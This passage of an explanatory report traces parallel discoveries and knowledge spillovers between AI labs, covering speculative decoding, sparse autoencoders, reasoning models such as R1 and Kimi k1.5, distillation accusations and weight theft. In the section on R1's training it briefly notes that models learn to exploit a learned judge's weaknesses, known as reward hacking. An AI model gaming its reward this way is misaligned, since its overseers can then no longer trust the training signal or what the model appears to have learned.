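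Chen and colleagues state that they worked "concurrently and independently" of the Google team and that the core idea is the same. Leviathan and colleagues call the DeepMind version "an independent implementation". This is slightly weaker, because a team can independently implement something it has read about. Three months might have been enough time to do that, so the evidence for independent discovery is largely DeepMind's own statement. The two groups had the same parent company, used the same kind of chip, and thanked the same specialist, Blake Hechtman, in their papers. They therefore faced nearly the same bottleneck with nearly the same tools, though none of this shows that the idea passed from one group to the other.

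Xia, Ge and colleagues (2022), at Peking University and Microsoft, published a related method first. They announced it in March 2022 as "Generalized Aggressive Decoding" and had renamed it *Speculative Decoding* by September, two months before Google's paper. They also used a separate draft model, but their test for accepting its guesses was looser. It accepted any guess that was among the large model's most likely choices and not much less likely than its top choice. Their small translation models ran about five times faster, but the output could differ slightly from what the large model would have written alone. Google's paper does not cite their work.

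All three groups built on blockwise parallel decoding, a 2018 method that *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as the first attempt at speculative decoding. In that method, the large model itself drafts several tokens ahead, checks them together, and keeps a token only if it matches the model's single most likely choice. Several groups later worked on this approach, and two groups found the exact test for randomly chosen tokens three months apart.

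### Sparse autoencoders and research done in public

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often find that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts again. It takes a list x of neuron activations and produces a longer list f of "features", most of which are zero for any given input. From f it then makes a reconstruction x̂ of the original. Training minimises:

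‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f(i)|

The first part penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance.

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues published a paper applying this method to small language models. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published a longer study that split 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Many features responded to something a person could recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

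Neither group could have copied the other's finished paper in so short a time, but they had been reading each other's work for a year, and their decisions to try sparse autoencoders were much less independent than the papers themselves. Anthropic had set out the problem in September 2022. That December, Lee Sharkey, later one of Cunningham's co-authors, and two colleagues posted an interim report in which sparse autoencoders recovered known features from artificial data. By 2023 both groups had good reason to think the method would work.

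### Did the transformer have a twin?

A list of parallel discoveries leaves out ideas that only one group had. The transformer may be such an idea. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017.

Several groups shared its aim. Most translation systems at the time processed a sentence one word after another, which made training slow because chips could not handle the words in parallel. A team at Facebook had removed this bottleneck five weeks earlier with convolutions, which process neighbouring words together. DeepMind had tried something similar in 2016. Attention, which lets a model draw on the most relevant words, was already common as an addition to such systems. The transformer instead used attention for all communication between words:

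Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The model computes the matrices Q, K and V from the words. Comparing Q with K gives a score for how relevant each word is to every other word. To keep the scores from growing too large, the model divides them by √d, where d is the number of entries used in each comparison. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights for combining the rows of V.

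No other group is known to have produced an equivalent design. Facebook's translator came closest, but its design was quite different, and it scored about 25 on a standard English–German test, compared with the transformer's 28. So fast parallel translation was a multiple, while the transformer itself looks like a singleton. Merton would reply that anyone else who was close could have stopped after reading Google's paper. Nobody can check this, because there is no record of the projects that other labs abandoned in the summer of 2017.

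### GPT-3 and the decision to spend

GPT-3 seems to have been a singleton for a different reason. When OpenAI described the model in May 2020, other labs already had most of the ideas behind it. GPT-3 was a transformer much like GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

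Much of the argument for a bigger model was public too. In 2017 researchers at Baidu had reported that errors fall predictably as models and data sets grow. In January 2020 OpenAI published its own measurements for language models, in which the loss L fell with training compute C approximately as:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute would therefore lower the loss by about 11%. Google could have afforded to train with more compute. In 2019 it trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, with roughly a tenth of the compute that GPT-3 would need. By February 2020 Microsoft had a model with 17 billion parameters.

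Other labs did not build a model like GPT-3 first partly because they had little time. A lab that saw the case for scale only in January 2020 had four months to plan and finish a huge training run, while OpenAI had known its own results for longer. The formula also predicts only the loss, and it was hard to tell from an 11% drop what a model would be able to do. GPT-3's most striking ability was picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but most labs were adapting smaller models to one task at a time, which worked well. Large companies also had many other uses for their chips. Outsiders can only guess how much each reason mattered.

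Having an idea takes so little that many groups can do it at once. Committing resources to it means giving up something else, and someone with authority has to believe in the result before there is much evidence. Jordan's group invented Muon in small experiments, but it was Moonshot that later committed to training a trillion-parameter model with it. Speculative decoding required much less faith because a team could test it on existing models within weeks.

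GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had ideas its rivals lacked. It is better evidence that OpenAI was more willing to risk money on a published idea. In 2021 Huawei, AI21 Labs and others announced models of about the same size, but by then they knew from GPT-3's results what a model that large could do.

### Two teams, one AI model

In July 2026 two teams using the same AI model solved the same problem in unclonable encryption, a branch of quantum cryptography, on the same day. Unclonable encryption aims to stop an attacker from turning one encrypted message into two readable copies. The attacker may split the encrypted message between two partners, Bob and Charlie, who cannot communicate. Both then receive the key. If the message is one bit, they can both get it right half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance. A good scheme keeps them from doing noticeably better. Earlier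 schemes were too slow to use, gave only weak security or relied on idealised assumptions.

According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, and Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, both heard about the problem at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in the same month. Each took it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Sahai and his collaborator, Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara, submitted their paper at 10:35 in the morning, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later. Neither paper was public when a mutual acquaintance noticed the overlap.

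Both teams used the same kind of scheme. The key assigns one of four settings (I, X, Y or Z) to each of n quantum bits. I means "ignore this one" and the others name measurements, each with a result of +1 or −1. The sender prepares the quantum bits so that the results multiply to +1 if the message is 0 and to −1 if it is 1. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proves that the chance of both partners recovering the message is at most:

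1/2 + 1/2 · √(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 quantum bits, that is about 50.05%. Ragavan calls the rival construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own, apart from a different argument for one step.

The teams used AI in different ways. Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time and then redirected it. Its first proofs gave bounds that were too weak. It found a complete proof in the sixth round, after he had pushed it towards simpler techniques. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that has AI models propose and criticise solutions. The teams have since merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which reports that humans asked the question and AI helped with everything else, including the approach and the proof.

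A group in Lyon studied the same family of schemes at the same time (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*). They had the idea themselves in May, before the Berkeley talk, by generalising a scheme that Botteron had published with Anne Broadbent and others, and they used older AI models for support. For the version in Ragavan's paper, however, they proved security only against attackers whose quantum systems were limited in size. People were evidently already reaching this kind of scheme from the existing literature, so the shared model may not explain the whole coincidence. The model and the talk together better explain why two full proofs arrived on the same day.

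### What shared AI tools do to independence

A new model can make a hard problem easier for everyone at once. Ragavan had tried this problem a couple of years earlier and failed, but with the new model he solved it in about two weeks. Ananth told Scientific American that researchers who hear of an open problem now first check whether GPT can solve it. If that habit spreads, parallel discoveries should become more common, because many people will try the same obvious thing on the same day.

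These multiples will also be less independent. Suppose a model can solve half the open problems in a field, and a skilled team gets the answer to a solvable problem from it 80% of the time. Each team then has a 40% chance of solving a given problem. If two teams' chances were independent, both would succeed 16% of the time. Because they use the same model, both succeed 32% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8). The second success adds little evidence that the idea was "in the air", since it may show only that the model could solve the problem.

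The duplication continued in August, when *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) listed two other groups that had generalised the new proof at the same time as its own authors. It also listed two groups that had separately proved versions of another theorem about unclonable encryption. AI may not be responsible for all of this duplication, because one good paper can lead to several parallel discoveries without any help from AI.

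Two university teams with the same subscription have access to the same models, but a frontier lab can use its best model internally before anyone else has it. If such models become a major source of research ideas, a lab with a better one could make discoveries that its rivals cannot yet match. Parallel discoveries would then become more common among people who use public models and perhaps rarer among the labs.

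### The cases side by side

| Case | First disclosures | Shared predecessors | Contact between groups | Did later groups know of an earlier success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 to 1986 | Chain rule, early neural networks | Little | Apparently not |
| Variational autoencoders | December 2013, January 2014 | Work on approximate inference | Same research community | Unlikely in so short a time |
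| Image captioning | October to November 2014 | Image networks, neural translation, captioned photographs | Small, close community | Possibly, from the October paper |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Attention, convolutional translation | Not applicable | No twin found |
| GPT-3 | May 2020, similar models in 2021 | GPT-2, measurements of scaling | OpenAI's publications | Yes |
| Speculative decoding (exact version) | November 2022, February 2023 | Blockwise parallel decoding | Same parent company | DeepMind says it worked independently |
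| Sparse autoencoders | September and October 2023 | Anthropic's 2022 paper, Sharkey's interim report | They read each other's work | They had seen promising early results |
| Unclonable encryption | Same day in July 2026 | Botteron and Broadbent's scheme, the Berkeley talk, the same AI model | None found before submission | No |

Backpropagation, which perhaps has the strongest claim to independent discovery, took 16 years. The 2026 proofs appeared three hours apart, and the groups behind them had shared a talk, a literature and an AI model. In these cases, at least, the groups that matched each other quickly already had much in common. A lab that matches its rivals within months may therefore owe much of its speed to the papers, people and tools it shares with them, and might take far longer if it lost access to those.

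Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, these cases are not evidence of how common multiples are, because a different choice of famous methods could have produced a table full of singletons. The cases also come almost entirely from published work, so they would not include a training trick that three labs found last year and all kept secret.

A fairer test would start with a list compiled for another purpose, such as every component of the recipe for Kimi K2. Researchers could decide in advance how similar two methods must be to count as the same, then look for others who had discovered each component. They would still miss discoveries that labs kept secret, unless the labs agreed to open their records.

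## How ideas travel from one lab to another

Economists use the word "spillover" for a benefit that others get from one firm's research without paying for it. AI labs benefit from each other's papers and released models, from only the news that something works, from conversations, from hiring each other's employees, and from training on the outputs of rivals' models. Theft is another route. Each route transmits different information, so blocking one may protect less of a lab's research than the lab hopes.

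Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek and Moonshot each released a model with similar scores in mathematics and explained how they had trained it.

### Papers and open-weight models

When a lab publishes a paper, every rival can read about the idea that day. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model depended on a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, and any lab could have tried it that week. But papers usually leave out the training data, most of the software and nearly all the failed experiments.

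An open-weight release passes on more, because other groups can run the model, adapt it and train their own models on its answers. They still can't see the data or the code behind it, but this did not long delay a small-scale reproduction of R1. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), a paper on reasoning over long texts, cites TinyZero, a reproduction from the same month as R1's report. TinyZero was a very small model that learned to solve arithmetic puzzles, so it confirmed the method without coming near R1's abilities.

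Labs have restricted what they publish and when. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training compute, and gave competition as one of its reasons. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that year to hold back papers until the work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay may let the lab train a model with an idea before anyone else can, though it does not keep the idea secret for good.

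Companies' policies on releasing weights also vary and change. Epoch AI points out that Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, and that Meta has gone back and forth. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a motivation.

### What o1's release gave away

OpenAI published detailed results for o1 but very little about how it trained the model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model to write a long "chain of thought" before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000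 answers raised it to 93%.

Two charts were probably more useful to rivals than o1's scores. One plotted the model's accuracy on the AIME, a math competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used to think about each problem. Accuracy rose steadily in both, which gave other labs a reason to invest heavily in the approach.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, the training problems, how it scored attempts or how much compute it used. It published a few sample chains of thought but hid the raw chains from users, who saw a summary written by the model. Its reasons for hiding them included "competitive advantage". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took that to mean stopping other companies from training on o1's reasoning.

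Rivals can learn from a product that a different approach is possible, even if the method stays secret. When Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever that a company's product would show others how to build the same thing, Sutskever disagreed. He thought the method would remain unclear, but "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information."

A rival's release can make a project worth attempting even if it doesn't reveal how to do it. Suppose a project would cost a lab $20 million and be worth $100 million if it worked. If the lab gives it a 10% chance, the expected return is $10 million, so the lab does something else. If a rival's release raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return becomes $50 million and the project is a good bet.

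Knowing that a result is possible can help other labs reach it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did it in 1954. Its best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which easily won a contest in late 2020 for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching it. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a common measure of similarity to the true shape, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

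The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew in outline that AlphaFold 2 took in the sequences of related proteins, used attention, and produced the structure in a single trained system that handled rotations in space correctly. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training tricks, which DeepMind didn't publish until the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Compute was not much of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2.

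So a demonstration and a sketch were enough for a capable group to get most of the way to the same result. But the group came from a laboratory that had worked on protein structure for decades, and a team of newcomers probably would not have done as well with the same hints.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Labs usually show a model many worked examples before starting reinforcement learning, and most considered this step necessary. DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, an experiment that skipped it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team did so because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

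For each question, the model wrote 16 separate attempts. A program checked whether each final answer was correct, or ran the code if the question asked for code, and also checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. GRPO then compared each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i receives reward r(i), its "advantage" is:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

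Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question.

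GRPO simplified an older method, PPO, which trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt will eventually earn. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is hard when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of attempts at the same problem.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it started to review its own work. But the answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

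To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

- The team showed the base model several thousand examples of readable reasoning.
- It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
- The resulting model wrote many solutions. DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples.
- A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless, as judged by other neural networks.

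The readable examples initially lowered the AIME score to 59%. The later stages raised it to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, suggests that the stages come in this order because strict right-or-wrong rewards protect a new skill while it is fragile, and softer rewards become safe only once the skill is solid.

DeepSeek was fairly open about what had not worked. It avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking. Even in the final stage, it used the helpfulness judge only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The original version of the report also described two failed approaches. One was to reward each step of an argument, but the team found it hard to define a step and harder to check whether it was right. The other was Monte Carlo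 tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as game-playing programs do with moves. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough network to guide the search.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5

Moonshot reached a similar design. Its model also made several attempts at each question and learned from how each one compared with the group's average, but Moonshot did not divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, a correct attempt would count for +0.75 and a wrong one for −0.25. Moonshot also left out the second network, for a slightly different reason. That network would have penalised wrong turns, but Moonshot wanted the model to practise taking them and recovering.

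The Decoder noted in its coverage of the launch that both teams found they could do without tree search. They released their models on the same day, so neither could have copied this from the other's report. But GRPO had been public for almost a year by then, and researchers at both companies had read much of the same literature.

There were real differences too. Moonshot started with a small set of worked examples, while R1-Zero had none. It trained on images as well as text. It let the model write up to 128,000 tokens, and saved computing time by pausing very long attempts and resuming them in the next round. It also tried to stop answers from growing needlessly long. Within each group of attempts, it calculated:

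λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

Moonshot adjusted the reward for each correct attempt according to its length, adding up to 0.5 for the shortest and subtracting up to 0.5 for the longest. A wrong attempt could lose points for being long but could not gain any for being short. Moonshot found that this slowed learning at the start, so it introduced the penalty only later in training.

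Moonshot reported fewer outright failures than DeepSeek. Models sometimes guess the right answer after bad reasoning, and the scoring program then rewards that reasoning, so Moonshot removed questions that the model could answer by guessing. It also found that the model learned more slowly from the best attempts alone than when it also learned from poor ones.

DeepSeek helped other labs by releasing R1's weights, which Moonshot did not do with k1.5. But Jim Fan, an NVIDIA researcher quoted in Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5*, thought Moonshot's paper had much more detail than DeepSeek's on the engineering, such as how to divide the work among chips.

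### Conversation and changes of job

Labs rarely publish tacit knowledge or news of failed experiments, but people can pass on both, and some of this gets out in conversation. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve simple mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that it was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. Rivals in San Francisco could presumably have heard more than journalists did. After the release, three of the researchers discussed the model publicly in a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which has the same title as the announcement.

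A researcher who changes labs brings far more knowledge than a conversation can convey, although not the old lab's code, records or chips. In California, researchers can change labs quickly. Since 1872, state law has voided almost any contract that stops a person from working in a lawful profession, trade or business, with the main exception being for people who sell a business. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and a researcher can leave one on Friday and start at the other on Monday. Laws that took effect in 2024 extended the rule to non-compete agreements signed in other states.

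There is decent evidence that rules on non-competes affect how often people change employers. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in 2006 that people in California's computer industry changed employers more often than people in computer clusters elsewhere. The difference did not appear in other industries, so local habits may explain part of it. Michigan provides a cleaner test, because it seems to have lifted its ban on non-competes by accident in 1985. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers less often, especially those with narrow technical specialities, as many AI researchers have.

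The rule does not apply to every lab. English law allows reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff in London not to work for rivals for up to a year. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

Trade-secret law limits what people can take with them to a new job, even in California. Engineers may use their general skills but may not bring documents or use a former employer's specific secrets. Those secrets can include negative results, such as proof that an expensive method fails. It is very hard to stop people from using negative results, because nobody can see why a new colleague advised against an experiment. Courts in some states can block a job change on the grounds that the employee would inevitably use the former employer's secrets, but California's courts have rejected this argument.

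Lawsuits therefore tend to be about copied files. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it did not point to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it. Labs seem able to use the courts against employees who copy files, but they seem to have little hope of stopping former employees from using ideas they remember.

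Researchers move between leading labs and followers in both directions. Epoch AI mentions some who left OpenAI for the much smaller French lab Mistral AI, but others go the opposite way, and many leave universities for the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. In its 2025 hiring campaign, Meta offered well-known researchers far more.

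### Training on a rival's outputs

Through distillation, a lab can copy the behaviour of another lab's model without knowing how it was trained. This saves the most work on problems that a weaker model almost never solves. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of even one success is 1.6% (1 − 0.999¹⁶), so the model would learn nothing from most groups under GRPO. If training on a stronger model's solutions raises the success rate to 10%, the chance becomes 81%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes much the same process in CNAS (2026). A model normally has to improve through rounds of training that build on each other, and distillation lets a follower skip some of them.

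DeepSeek tested distillation on its own model, R1. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models to imitate R1. Epoch AI compares the results by model size on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
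| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model scored higher than GPT-4o on the AIME, but on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it did only a little better than chance. A small model can apparently learn a way of working through problems much more easily than it can store a lot of scientific knowledge.

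DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without showing it R1's answers. After more than 10,000 steps, that model scored 47% on the AIME, while the version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. At least for a model of this size, distillation took less compute and gave better results.

Hiding o1's reasoning did not stop distillation. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

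### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

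When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, as a substitute for the hidden reasoning. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers for its own reinforcement learning.

How much the campaigns could have achieved depends partly on their size. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax would have obtained around 100 billion tokens, far more than DeepSeek needed to distil R1. DeepSeek's own campaign would have yielded only 1.5 billion.

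Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the records. The company also has interests at stake, because it competes with the labs it accused and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthened the case for those limits.

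Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, responded by telling the state-run Global Times that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Chinese officials have also defended distillation as a standard technique. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they told their American counterparts in July that they were willing to act against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

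In a September advisory, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The article adds that none of the figures show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was distilled when asked about it (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

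Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, writes that ByteDance's founder reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is accurate, at least one large Chinese company considered distillation quite valuable.

Terms of use are a weak defence. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. But companies that resell access can hide a lab's prompts among those of ordinary customers, and Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Technical measures may work better. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic claims that new safeguards cut the data lost to distillers by 90 to 99%. Chinese labs then allegedly turned to OpenAI's models. Nobody outside the companies has verified either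 claim.

### Theft

A rival that stole a model's weights would immediately have the model's full abilities, with none of the losses of distillation. It could train the stolen model further, but it would not learn from the weights how to make the next one. Stolen documents and code reveal parts of how a model was made, but the thief still has to get the chips and do the training.

The known cases of theft mostly involve documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them, while secretly working with Chinese companies. He pasted the text into a notes application and saved it as PDFs, and Google did not notice for months. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read employees' discussions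 on an internal OpenAI forum in 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

Model weights have leaked too. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

A large model's size gives it a little protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A thief could copy that in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need almost 12 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had started to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, partly to give itself time to notice a theft.

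### What explains the timing of reasoning models

OpenAI's demonstration of o1 in September 2024 is the best explanation for why so many labs released reasoning models soon afterward. The main ingredients had been public for months, but no lab outside OpenAI had used them to produce a competitive model. Everyone learned from the demonstration that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it used, and that more compute would keep improving it. Several other labs released competitive models that winter.

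Some labs must already have been partway to a reasoning model when OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek previewed its own on 20 November, ten weeks later, which is very little time to build one from nothing. It had been using GRPO on mathematics since at least February. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article from the time, notes that Anthropic's models were already producing some hidden "thinking" text before o1. An Epoch AI researcher had heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, but it would fit a lab that already had most of the components and needed a reason to combine them.

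It is therefore hard to say how much later these models would have come without o1. If DeepSeek was already planning a large run, the announcement may have saved it only weeks. If DeepSeek was still dividing its effort between tree search, step-by-step rewards and simpler methods, the announcement could have saved it much more time. OpenAI did not say which of these to choose, and the failures listed in R1's report suggest that DeepSeek's team had to find out for itself.

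Distillation explains less than the later accusations might suggest. R1-Zero learned from whether its answers were right, without examples of anyone's reasoning, and OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning. Claude could not have been the source either, since Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the team says was unintentional. Such text may well have given R1-Zero a better starting point, but it was already on the web before o1, so it can't explain why R1-Zero appeared when it did.

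Job changes could have spread ideas among the American labs, which are close neighbours. They are less likely to explain the Chinese labs' work, since no member of the o1 team is publicly known to have joined DeepSeek or Moonshot in those months. There is no public evidence of theft in this case.

### Why spillovers need not favour the follower

As with Muon, an improvement that helps both labs equally doesn't change the gap in effective compute between them. But a spillover can help the follower more than the leader. If the leader has ten times as much compute, and a method makes the follower three times as efficient and the leader 1.5 times as efficient, the gap shrinks from tenfold to fivefold.

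Most of these channels carry ideas in both directions. Researchers at the richest labs could read the R1 and Kimi k1.5 reports as easily as anyone else, and they had more chips to act on what they read. A lab that publishes its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret may give away more than it receives. Gossip probably favours the leaders as well, because the labs with the most compute are clustered around San Francisco, according to Epoch AI.

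Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a strong model usually gains less from training on a weaker model's outputs. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a follower several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, and much more efficient on a few narrow ones, though it considers the evidence weak. Distilled models may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work, and a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to build reasoning across many kinds of task. Leaders can also limit distillation by reserving their best models for themselves or for customers they trust.

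Epoch AI concludes that copying and distillation together would probably narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. It says a very large breakthrough could be an exception, and reasoning models may have been one. By its rough estimates, R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1. Even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during that time. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, still use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if they could learn everything they needed from their rivals.

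## What a lab can keep to itself, and what it is worth

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether developers with small budgets can catch up with rich ones, lists reasons why an innovation might not spread from one lab to others. A company may have data that nobody else has, or keep an algorithm secret. Its method may work only with its own combination of models, chips and agent software (the programs that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Other labs may also lack its records of failed experiments, its engineering skill or its chips.

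### Secrets in a few lines of code

Dario Amodei gave the best-known estimate of what an algorithmic secret is worth at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). While asking the American government to help AI companies defend themselves against industrial espionage, he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

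The figure is easy to believe. If a training run costs C with the help of an improvement whose compute factor is M, the improvement saves:

(M − 1) × C

Amodei estimates that a common improvement has a compute factor of about 1.2. On a $500 million run, that saves $100 million. At Moonshot's figure of 1.9, Muon would save $450 million on the same run, and its core is only a few lines of code. Budgets have also grown since Amodei spoke. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier. A trick that cut that bill by 1% would have saved nearly $90 million.

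But a secret this short is about the easiest kind to copy. A departing employee can remember it, and a rival can find it independently. The saving stops being an advantage once everyone has it, so its value to one lab depends on how many training runs the lab completes before then.

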